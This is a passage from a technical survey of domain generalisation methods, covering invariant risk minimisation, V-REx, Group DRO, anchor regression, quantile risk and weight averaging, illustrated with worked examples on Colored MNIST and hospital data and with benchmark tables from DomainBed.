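The shape rule's losses add up to 0.279 more, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ exceeds about 19, and the lower V-REx objective only if β exceeds about 37. The penalty weight needed depends on how much colour's reliability varies between sources. If colour agreed with the label 75% and 95% of the time, the average would be the same but both penalties on the colour rule would be four times as large. Consistent with this, *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) found that IRMv1 does better as the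 misleading correlation varies more between training domains. If colour were equally reliable in every source, neither penalty would discourage relying on it.

The trained networks came fairly close to these figures. The V-REx row comes from Krueger and colleagues, who kept the IRM experiment's settings and replaced only the penalty.

| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
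|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Pooled ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM achieved most of the performance possible for a model that ignores colour. However, Krueger and colleagues report that some scores in their table came from tuning on the test domain. IRM's advantage over pooled ERM disappears when researchers choose the settings by validating on source data, and Krueger and colleagues found the same for V-REx.

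The two penalties fail in different circumstances. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the training domains also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades. At high levels of imbalance, IRM did not beat chance with any of 340 random settings. V-REx beat chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of its trials on the three versions, so it could work but was hard to tune.

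V-REx does worse when some domains are noisier than others. In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y with noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂ with noise of variance 1. If σ² is 10 in one source and 20 in the other, predicting Y from X₁ gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20, whereas predicting it from X₂ gives an error of 1 in both. V-REx therefore selects X₂ over X₁ at any β, and the model fails in a domain where X₂ is recorded differently. The only linear predictors with no IRMv1 penalty are X₁ itself and the constant zero, so a large enough λ leads to X₁.

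### How many domains IRM needs

Colored MNIST has a single misleading cue, but medical images may have hundreds. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses what IRM requires when there are many such cues. In its model, each record has some invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d_e environmental features, whose averages for each label vary between domains. The learner sees only a mixture of all these features but has unlimited data from each of E sources.

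Suppose the observed data are a linear mixture of invariant and environmental features. If the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of environmental features, d_e, then under mild conditions any informative linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint uses only the invariant features. If E is d_e or less, and the environments' average environmental features are linearly independent, some solution that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower source loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM will select it over that predictor.

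With too few source hospitals, a combination of environmental features can be stable across all of them and still fail in a new one. For example, two hospitals might record two such features that are independent with variance 1 given the label. Sick patients average 1 and 2 on these features in the first hospital and 2 and 1 in the second, and healthy patients have the same averages with the signs reversed. Each feature's averages differ between the hospitals, but the sum averages 3 for sick patients and −3 for healthy patients in both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. In a third hospital where sick patients average −1 and −2 and healthy patients average 1 and 2, that classifier gets most patients wrong. Such a combination generally does not exist when there are more source hospitals than environmental features, so five source hospitals can rule out at most four environmental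 features.

For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that even this guarantee fails. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features wherever training records are common and behaves like pooled ERM everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can match the invariant predictor on all but about four in a million training records, so its IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. In a domain far from all the sources, it behaves like pooled ERM on nearly every record, and if the cues are strongly reversed there, its error rate is at least about 97.5%. Similar results hold for V-REx. A low penalty is therefore not evidence of invariance outside the training data, although the theorem does not show that training would produce such a predictor.

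*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that IRMv1's restriction to linear classifiers can make it miss invariances in very simple problems and generalise worse than pooled ERM. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) attributes the method's unreliability to a flaw in the IRM formulation itself.

### Where trained networks go wrong

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, devised a way to locate the errors of a trained model. They freeze its features and refit the last layer with labels from the new domain, which is legitimate for diagnosis though not for training. Suppose a model errs on 5% of records in the training domains and 30% in a new one. A last layer refitted to the new domain alone errs there on 12%, and one refitted to all the domains together errs there on 15%. The 30 points then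 divide as follows:

| Part of the error | Points |
|---|---|
| The model does not fit the training domains | 5 |
| The features do not separate the classes in the new domain | 7 |
| No single last layer suits both old and new domains | 3 |
| A suitable last layer exists, but training did not find it | 15 |

On a custom version of Colored MNIST with five domains and a random colour code in each, most methods made features from the training domains indistinguishable, but features from unseen domains still differed. The features separated the classes well in every domain, but errors on unseen domains were usually above 80% because the last layer did not fit those domains. The one method that succeeded, with a test error of 9%, penalises statistical dependence between features and domain. At the right penalty strength, its features matched in the unseen domains too.

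The methods failed differently on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from five hospitals. They achieved their aim of making the features of the unseen hospitals about as hard to tell apart as those of the training hospitals. But the features no longer reliably separated tumour from healthy tissue at the new hospitals, and the degree of invariance did not correlate with the error. Even pooled ERM developed this problem as training went on.

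Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on everyday photographs, froze its features, which differed clearly between hospitals, and trained only the last layer. Error at the test hospital was 7.7% with pooled ERM and 8.1% with the IRM penalty added, against 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The experiment shows that a model can work at a new hospital without removing hospital information from its features. It does not prove that removing this information is harmful, because pretraining may account for much of the improvement over training from scratch.

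### Causal predictors on tabular data

Tabular data allow a more direct test, because a researcher can choose covariates by what they mean. The causes of an outcome should be the safest covariates, because if the mechanism that produces Y from its causes is the same everywhere, so is the probability of Y given those causes, whatever happens to the other covariates. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether relying on causes helps in practice, using 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains. For each task, they selected the covariates that causally influence the outcome, trained models in one domain and tested them in another.

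In every task, models that used all the covariates were more accurate than models restricted to the causal ones, in both the training domain and the new domain. Causal methods for domain generalisation did no better than standard models restricted to the causal covariates. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or selected covariates that performed no better than those the researchers chose. The findings also held in checks that allowed for misclassified covariates.

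This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees protection against the worst shift, not accuracy under a typical one. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses colour is more accurate than one that uses shape in any target where colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. In the example with X₁ and X₂, a developer who drops X₂ accepts at least ten times the error to guard against a change in X₂. Nastl and Hardt's domains evidently did not differ enough for that kind of protection to improve accuracy. Sixteen tasks don't cover every shift, and spurious cues in images may be less stable than covariates in a survey. But for tabular data, the result is good evidence against dropping non-causal covariates by default.

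### Adding to invariance or replacing it

Some defenders of these methods answer that the usual tests don't contain the problem the methods solve. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a suitable dataset needs misleading correlations that reverse, or at least weaken sufficiently, in the new domain. Where they reverse, accuracy on the sources no longer strongly predicts accuracy on the target. On the image collections that Vedantam and colleagues studied, source accuracy predicted target accuracy fairly well, so those collections may be poor tests of causal methods. This explains why the methods don't beat pooled ERM on standard benchmarks, whose scores a later section reports. It also limits the case for using them to targets where the developer has reason to expect a reversal.

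Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, concede that pooled ERM often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They say this is because the available sources usually don't determine which features are invariant, and because a model restricted to invariant features may predict poorly in the particular target. They propose using a few labelled target records, which neither MSDA nor DG allows.

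In this scheme, the developer uses causal knowledge to list a few covariate sets that might be invariant. For skin cancer, one set might contain only the causes, and another might add a symptom that might not look the same in both populations. The developer trains a linear regression on each set with the plentiful source data, then uses the target labels to choose or combine the regressions. If the best candidate beats the others by Δ in target error, the developer needs on the order of 1/Δ labels, times the logarithm of the number of candidates. Simple cross-validation may need about 1/Δ². For Δ = 0.1 and ignoring constants, that is 10 labels instead of 100. With substantially fewer than 1/Δ labels, no algorithm can reliably find the better candidate. Causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large, because the candidates then differ most.

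Another approach trains a model on both stable and unstable information. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, use it to outline organs and lesions in three-dimensional scans. They take stable features from a network pretrained on synthetic images. Training on those features alone did no better than training on the scans with heavy augmentation (random changes to the training images). A model given both tends to make little use of the stable features, because the raw scan predicts so well in the source data. Their method, MaskGen, randomly blanks out input channels during training, so the model must sometimes predict without the raw scan. They report strong gains across changes of scanner type, site and disease severity.

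They prove that in any domain the best predictor using both inputs beats the best one using only stable features. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the best predictor using both inputs can be different in each domain. On Colored MNIST, a fixed model trained on the sources scores 10% by relying on colour, because the link between colour and label is reversed in the test domain. Someone who knew about the reversal could score 90% by predicting the opposite label. Masking makes the model use the stable features, but it doesn't limit how much the raw scan can distort its predictions.

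In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace the single invariant rule with a separate classifier for each source. Their method, LADDER, learns one set of features for the label, using gradient reversal to remove domain information, and another for "style", such as habitat in wildlife photographs. It then fits each source's classifier to the label features from that source. To predict for a batch of unlabelled target records, it measures the distance d_e between their styles and those of each source. It averages the outputs of the classifiers from the K nearest sources, with weights proportional to exp(−d_e/τ). With τ = 1, two sources at distances 1 and 2 get weights of 73% and 27%. The researchers report higher accuracy on satellite images and camera-trap photographs.

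LADDER assumes that domains with similar styles have similar prediction rules. It would therefore fail, as pooling does, on two hospitals with identical patients but different admission rules. It also needs sources close to the target. Part of its error bound shrinks as (K/E)^{1/m}, where E is the number of sources and m is the number of dimensions in which styles vary. For a fixed K, halving that part takes four times as many sources if m is 2 and 32 times as many if m is 5. A developer with only five source hospitals will rarely have one that is close to the sixth. A developer who expects some cues to shift can instead assume a limit on how far they shift and rely on them partly, as in anchor regression, which the next section covers.

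## Training for the worst population

Pooled ERM minimises average error, so it can produce a model with a large error in one source hospital in exchange for slightly smaller errors in the other four. The methods in this section are instead designed to produce a model that still works in unfavourable populations. They differ mainly in which of these populations they account for.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the largest of the source losses:

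$$\min_f\;\max_e\;R_e(f)$$

The usual algorithm for neural networks comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Training only on the worst domain at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm shifts weight towards it gradually. Every domain starts with the same weight q_e. At each step the weights change to

$$q_e\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_e\exp(\eta R_e)}{\sum_j q_j\exp(\eta R_j)}$$

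and the model then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The constant η sets how fast the weights move. In practice the algorithm estimates the losses from small random batches.

Suppose three hospitals have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and η is 1. The exponentials of the losses are 1.105, 1.221 and 1.822, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights after one update.

| | Hospital with loss 0.1 | Hospital with loss 0.2 | Hospital with loss 0.6 | Weighted loss |
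|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| After one update | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| After two updates | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The table holds the losses fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. In training, the third hospital's loss should fall as its weight rises. If the loss never fell, that hospital would have 98% of the weight after ten updates.

Reweighting has no effect on a network that fits its training data perfectly, because every loss is then zero. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on the task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where the smallest of four groups was blond men. After ordinary training, pooled ERM and Group DRO both scored 41.1% in their worst group. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the network's parameters, Group DRO scored 86.7% and pooled ERM 37.8%. In a further comparison with more tuning,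 pooled ERM scored 47.8%, equal weights for the groups 83.3% and Group DRO 88.9%, so equal weighting achieved most of the gain. On a language task, however, equal weights scored slightly below pooled ERM, and Group DRO scored 11 points above it. All of these test groups also appeared in training, so the results are limited evidence of how the methods would perform on a new population.

### Mixtures of the sources and nothing else

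If a target is a mixture of the sources with proportions λ_e, its loss is the same mixture of the source losses:

$$R_T(f)=\sum_e\lambda_e R_e(f)\;\le\;\max_e R_e(f)$$

Group DRO therefore minimises the worst loss over all mixtures, the same set of targets that Mansour and colleagues considered. It gives no guarantee for other targets.

The test domain of Colored MNIST is outside the set, because colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time there, compared with at least 80% in any mixture of the two training domains. A rule that gives colour's label a probability of 80% has losses of 0.500 and 0.362 in the training domains, while the shape rule has a loss of 0.562 in both. The colour rule's worst loss is lower, so Group DRO selects it, as pooling does. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) trained networks on these data in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*.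 In the test domain, Group DRO scored 29.0%, pooled ERM 27.9% and V-REx 71.6%. Krueger and colleagues argue that new domains will often be outside the mixtures when domains can differ in many ways.

### When one domain is harder than the rest

A hospital's loss can be high because the model fits it poorly or because no model could predict well there. Group DRO treats the two cases alike. If 20% of a hospital's labels are flipped at random, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss there is 0.50, even for a model that can determine every true label. Group DRO can then keep all the weight on that hospital while losses at the others are as high as 0.50.

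In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) produced this failure with a linear classifier and three groups, one of which had 20% of its training labels flipped. Group DRO trained only on the noisy group. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their alternative, which favours the groups whose gradients most reduce the average loss across all groups.

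Besides noise, the features recorded in a domain can affect its lowest achievable loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals with the same kind of patients, one of which records more tests. It therefore minimises the largest regret across domains. A domain's regret, also called excess loss, is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model in the class can reach there.

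*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two domains. The outcome is always 0.1 in one domain, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. The only candidate predictions are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Prediction | Squared error, constant domain | Squared error, noisy domain | Worst error | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
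| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case rule picks 0.6, which lowers the loss by 0.03 in the noisy domain but raises it by 0.21 in the other. The regret rule picks 0.3. But the regret rule can also choose badly. Agarwal and Zhang describe one model with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two domains, and a second with losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. If a third model has losses of 0 and 1, the first two both have large regret in the first domain. The rule then picks the first model because its regret there is slightly smaller, even though its loss in the second domain is 0.9 rather than 0.4.

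A simpler safeguard is to limit how far the weights can move. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty, with strength λ, on the weights' divergence from equal weights, which makes the least favourable weights proportional to exp(R_e/λ). With λ = 1, the weights of the three hospitals above would never go beyond the values they reached after one update. Individual outliers need a different treatment, and *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a variant of DRO that discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples.

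### Anchor regression

To cover targets outside the mixtures, a method has to assume something about how domains differ. Anchor regression, by Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assumes that a new domain shifts in the same directions as the sources but possibly further. An anchor is a variable that records where differences in the data come from, and here it is the hospital's identity. For a linear model with coefficients β, and with X and Y centred beforehand, the estimator minimises

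$$\sum_e\left[\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2}\right],\qquad \bar r_e=\frac1{n_e}\sum_{i\in e}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)$$

The mean residual r̄_e is the amount by which the model predicts too low, on average, in domain e. With γ = 1 the penalty vanishes, leaving pooled least squares. A larger γ pushes the average error in every hospital closer to zero, even if errors for individual patients get larger. If there are more covariates than hospitals, a linear model can usually make every mean residual zero. Each domain's term in the penalty is proportional to n_e, so a large hospital can dominate it, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise equal weights when domain sizes are very uneven.

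The guarantee requires a linear causal model in which each source adds a fixed shift m_e to the covariates, the outcome or unrecorded variables, and the effects then spread through the system. Let p_e be the share of records from source e. For γ of 1 or more, the anchor objective, per record, equals the highest expected squared error over all new shifts v that satisfy

$$vv^\top\;\preceq\;\gamma\sum_e p_e\,m_e m_e^\top$$

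In any direction, v may be up to √γ times as large as the sources' typical (root-mean-square) shift. The guarantee covers no shift in directions where the sources do not differ, and five hospitals can differ in at most four independent directions. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in the coefficients or in the amount of noise.

One of their examples could describe two hospitals, one that prescribes a drug freely and one that prescribes it sparingly, where doctors give more of it to sicker patients. The dose is X = A + H + noise, where A is +1 or −1 depending on the hospital and H is severity, which nobody records. The outcome is Y = X + 2H + noise, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of the dose is 1, but a high dose also indicates a sicker patient, so pooled regression gives a slope of 1.67. The anchor slope is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the expected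 squared error when a new hospital's policy shifts the dose by different amounts.

| Method | Slope | Shift of 1, as in the sources | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Anchor regression, γ → ∞ | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the guarantee covers shifts up to √5, or 2.24, and at that size this slope has the lowest error of the three. The model still uses the dose as a sign of severity, but less than pooling does. With unlimited γ it recovers the causal effect, which helps only for very large shifts. But in another of their examples, where the hospitals differ in the unrecorded variable, the causal slope does worse than pooled regression at every size of shift.

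### Anchor boosting and the choice of γ

Medical data often require nonlinear models. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear prediction with a sum of decision trees, using a method called anchor boosting. Ordinary boosting fits each new tree to the current residuals. Anchor boosting first adds γ − 1 times the hospital's mean residual to each patient's residual. If γ is 5, a patient with a residual of 0.5 in a hospital with a mean residual of 0.2 gets a target of 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.3. The algorithm fits the tree to these targets, then sets the leaf values to minimise the full anchor loss and adds a fraction of the tree, typically a tenth, to the model. For yes-or-no outcomes, it uses the gradient of the log-likelihood instead of the residual.

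The linear guarantee does not hold for trees. Trees predict a constant beyond the range of their training data, so they cannot follow a trend into a shifted population, though this also prevents absurd predictions. The case for anchor boosting is therefore empirical. In intensive care, it improved predictions for some new datasets, as described in a later section.

In theory, γ should match the size of the target's shift relative to the sources' shifts, which cannot be estimated from source data. Leave-one-domain-out selection assumes that the target will differ from the sources about as much as they differ from one another. Londschien and colleagues found that this method typically gave a γ between 1 and 4, which suited similar datasets but was too low for very dissimilar ones. Selecting on the worst held-out domain has the same problem as Group DRO, because some domains are noisier. Setting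 γ from knowledge of likely shifts is also unreliable, because the best value depended on the ordinary penalty on the coefficients. When Londschien and colleagues made that penalty ten times stronger, the best γ fell to about a tenth of its previous value.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest choosing γ to minimise a high percentile of the error across held-out domains. They tried this on two years of bicycle rentals, with each day as a domain. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th-percentile error, about 10% below that of least squares, although they found this value using the test days. Five hospitals are far too few to estimate a 90th percentile.

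### Maximin effects

*Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2014) proposes an estimator that maximises the explained variance in the worst domain. Explained variance is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting the mean. If the covariates have the same distribution in every domain and each domain has its own coefficients, the solution is the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of those coefficients.

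With one covariate and slopes of 1 and 3 in two hospitals, the maximin slope is 1, whereas minimising the worst squared error gives 2 if the noise is equal. With slopes of −1 and 3, the maximin slope is 0, because any other slope would predict less accurately than the mean outcome in one of the hospitals. A maximin slope of zero is a warning that the direction of an effect differs between sources. The method is also robust to unusual domains. Adding a hospital with a slope of 100 to those with 1 and 3 leaves the maximin slope at 1, but moves the slope that minimises the worst squared error from 2 to 50.5.

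*Magging* (2014) computes the maximin estimate simply, by fitting each group separately and combining the fits. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) shows that if covariate distributions differ, the solution depends on the target's covariates. This dependence makes a version for multi-source domain adaptation possible.

### Quantile risk

Eastwood and colleagues consider training for the worst case too pessimistic and training for the average too lenient. They treat domains as random draws and minimise the α-quantile of the loss across domains. A new domain's loss has probability α of being at or below this quantile. Setting α to 0.5 targets the median domain, and setting it to 1 targets the worst possible one.

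The algorithm estimates the distribution of losses across the source domains by replacing each loss with a small bell curve and adding the curves up, so the estimate allows for losses higher than any observed. If one assumes a normal distribution instead, the quantile is the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows with α. A high α therefore favours equal losses across domains, much as V-REx does. This is how the method can go beyond mixtures of the sources. The method scored 71.4% on Colored MNIST.

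On the wildlife photographs from WILDS, the 90th percentile of the loss across the test cameras was 2.73 for pooled ERM, 3.36 for Group DRO and 1.81 for quantile training with α = 0.9. Group DRO did worse than pooled ERM even on the worst camera (a loss of 5.54 against 5.25). Quantile training also had a lower average loss than pooled ERM, which its objective does not explain. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may not be random draws from the same population as the training cameras, in which case α is no longer the probability it is meant to be. They also acknowledge that α has a less precise meaning when there are only a few domains.

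### Three objectives, two models

Suppose two models have these percentage error rates in five hospitals. A model's 80% quantile is the lowest error rate that it stays at or below in at least four of the five hospitals.

| Model | Errors in the five hospitals | Average | 80% quantile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 5, 6, 7, 8, 34 | 12.0 | 8 | 34 |
| Even | 13, 13, 14, 14, 15 | 13.8 | 14 | 15 |

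The uneven model has the lower average error and the lower 80% quantile, while the even model has the lower worst-case error. But the comparison of quantiles depends on how one estimates them. If one fits a normal distribution to each model's five errors, the 80% quantile is about 22% for the uneven model and 14.5% for the even one, so the even model is now better on this measure too. With five hospitals, the choice of model depends as much on the assumed shape of the distribution as on α.

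The even model errs on only 15% of patients in the fifth hospital, so that hospital's data are not simply noisy. The even model therefore also does better on regret. Its error is at most 8 points above that of the better model in any hospital, while the uneven model's error is 19 points above the even model's in the fifth.

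## Augmentation, weight averaging and large pretrained models

A developer can also keep the pooled objective almost unchanged and alter the training data, how the final weights are computed, or the pretrained network from which training starts. Most of the scores below are averages over five of DomainBed's image collections, such as PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Training usually starts from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet's about 1.3 million labelled photographs. From there, pooled ERM averages 63.3%, or 64.2% with longer training on the largest collection.

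### Removing and mixing features

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images with the same labels, which assumes that the altered feature doesn't matter. If every digit in Colored MNIST gets a random colour, colour no longer predicts the label in the training data, and pooled ERM has to rely on shape. This works even with a single source domain, but the developer has to know which feature is unreliable. If stain colour helps to identify tumours in every hospital, changing it randomly removes useful information.

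Mixup needs no such knowledge. It blends two training examples and their labels, with a random proportion a between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde x=a\,x_i+(1-a)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde y=a\,y_i+(1-a)\,y_j$$

In the version for DG, the two examples come from different domains. MixStyle blends only what its designers regard as style, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature channel inside the network. It replaces the features z_i of one image with

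$$\big(a\sigma_i+(1-a)\sigma_j\big)\,\frac{z_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+a\mu_i+(1-a)\mu_j$$

and keeps that image's label.

In the comparison in *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021), Mixup between domains averaged 63.4% accuracy, against 63.3% for pooled ERM. MixStyle averaged 60.3%, against 64.2% for the pooled ERM that the researchers trained themselves. MixStyle was slightly ahead of that baseline on the two collections with the fewest classes, but 7 and 10 points behind on the two with the most. On PACS, ordinary Mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, both raised accuracy on the source domains but lowered it on the held-out domain, so testing only on the source domains would have favoured both. Mixup raised source accuracy from 96.6% to 97.3%, while held-out accuracy fell from 85.3% to 84.8%. CutMix gained 1.0 point on the source domains and lost 1.5 on the held-out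 domain.

### Holding out a source at every step

Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) builds the leave-one-domain-out idea into training. At each step it splits the sources into two groups, with losses F and G, and minimises

$$F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)\;\approx\;F(\theta)+\beta\,G(\theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. The second term on the left is the loss on the held-out group after a trial step that uses only the first group. The approximation holds for a small step size α. It shows that MLDG is pooled ERM plus a reward for gradients that agree, so it favours changes that help both groups of hospitals at once. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* lists meta-learning and gradient agreement as separate families of methods, but for small steps they are nearly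 the same thing. MLDG averaged 63.6%. Like the invariance penalties, it gives no protection against a feature that changes only in the new domain.

### Averaging weights

Training changes a network's weights slightly at every step, and the final weights are partly accidental. SWAD (Cha and colleagues) averages the weights from every step within a window, which is set by the loss on validation data from the sources. The window opens at the first measurement that neither of the next two improves on, and closes when six in a row exceed that loss by 20% or 30%, a sign of overfitting. SWAD's average accuracy was 66.9%, which the paper presents as a gain of 3.6 points over pooled ERM. The gain is 2.7 points over pooled ERM with the same longer training.

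Cha and colleagues explain the gain by flat minima. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. A new domain shifts the loss surface, and a model in the middle of a wide valley should suffer less from such a shift than one at its edge. They prove that, for N sources and a loss between 0 and 1,

$$R_T(\theta)\;<\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\gamma}\hat R_S(\theta+\Delta)\;+\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mathrm{Div}(S_i,T)\;+\;\text{a sampling term}$$

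The first term on the right is the highest average training loss within a distance γ of the weights, so it is small at a flat minimum. Div is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event in two domains. The proof assumes that the correct label for an input is the same in every domain.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that flatness does not reduce the divergence. If the target's images never overlap with those of the sources, the divergence term is 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound holds for any model. They also point out that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) optimises flatness directly but does worse than averaging. In Cha and colleagues' results, SAM averaged 64.5%, SWAD 66.9%, and the two together 65.5%. Cha and colleagues can reply that SWAD found flatter minima than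 SAM on PACS, but this does not explain why the combination did worse than SWAD alone. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues suspect that SAM makes the averaged weights too similar.

This suspicion fits the explanation that Ramé and colleagues prefer. If M networks have similar enough weights, averaging the weights is nearly the same as averaging the predictions. The expected squared error is then about

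$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

where the covariance measures how far the networks make the same random errors. With a variance of 1 and 20 networks, the last two terms add up to 0.91 if the covariance is 0.9 and to 0.53 if it is 0.5. Networks from a single run resemble one another, so their method, DiWA, averages the weights of separate runs with different settings and data orders. All the runs start from the same pretrained weights, because averaging the weights of unrelated networks generally produces a useless one. DiWA averaged 68.0%, but used 20 to 60 runs.

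Averaging helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with posterior drift. It does not reduce bias, and when P(Y | X) changes, all the networks make the same mistake. Ramé and colleagues confirm that averaging fails on Colored MNIST.

### ERM++

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tested how much careful training alone could improve pooled ERM. The table shows the effect of adding their steps one at a time.

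| Step added | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 63.7% |
| Average the weights over the run, after a short initial period | 66.0% |
| Train on all the source data, including the usual 20% for validation | 66.5% |
| Train four times as long | 67.0% |
| Train only the new last layer for the first 500 steps | 67.3% |
| Choose the length of training in a first run with validation data | 67.6% |
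| Start from weights pretrained with AugMix | 68.9% |

AugMix blends several altered versions of each photograph and trains the network to give consistent predictions for them. ERM++ also keeps training the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features within each batch. Freezing these layers, as many domain generalisation methods do, lowers the final score to 68.3%. Weight averaging accounts for almost half of the total gain, although each step's share depends on the order in which the steps are added. On satellite images from five world regions, ERM++ raised accuracy from 43.6% to 48.1%, but training the last layer first slightly reduced accuracy on these images.

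The choice of starting weights made a larger difference than most DG methods do. Teterwak and colleagues compared four sets of ImageNet weights, keeping the architecture fixed and leaving out the longer training. AugMix weights gave 68.4% and the standard ones 66.6%. A set called A1, tuned for high accuracy on ImageNet, gave only 62.3%, although it beats AugMix on ImageNet (80.4% against 79.0%). A leave-one-domain-out test is therefore a better way to choose starting weights than their published ImageNet scores.

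### Using an image-text model

OpenAI's CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. Training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent them). CLIP can therefore classify an image "zero-shot", without training on the task, by finding which of "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a horse" and so on has the embedding closest to the image's. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation.

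A developer with labelled source data can fine-tune all of the model's weights, or freeze them and train a linear classifier (a linear probe) on the features. Fine-tuning can learn new features, but it can also destroy useful old ones. The risk is greatest at the start, when a randomly initialised last layer sends meaningless corrections back through the network, so ERM++ trains that layer first. Freezing the weights avoids this problem and takes much less compute. In *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), fine-tuning gave no significant gain over frozen features from DINO, a model pretrained on images without labels or captions.

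PromptStyler, by Cho and colleagues, uses no source images. It learns a set of artificial words, each standing for a style, and inserts them into phrases such as "a S* style of a dog". One loss pushes the styles apart, and another keeps each phrase close to the plain word "dog". It then trains a classifier on the text embeddings of every combination of style and class, and applies it to image embeddings. With 80 styles and seven classes, the training set is 560 phrases. DPStyler, by Tang, Wan and colleagues (2024), draws new styles in every round of training, and adds a module to remove style from the features because CLIP's image embeddings still contain it.

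The approach can only simulate differences that can be described in words. *Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) argues that prompts capture overall lighting and colour but often miss local blur, noise and damaged edges, which are typical differences between scanners. The classes also need names that the text encoder can interpret, so the approach cannot handle a label that records a hospital's admission rule.

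### The starting model or the method

The same methods have been through DomainBed with both kinds of starting model. The second column below comes from the ERM++ paper's comparison, and the third from Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*

| Method | ResNet-50 from ImageNet | Transformer from OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the sources | – | 71.5% |
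| Pooled ERM | 64.2% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 64.5% | 65.0% |
| SWAD | 66.9% | 72.2% |
| MIRO | 65.9% | 75.0% |

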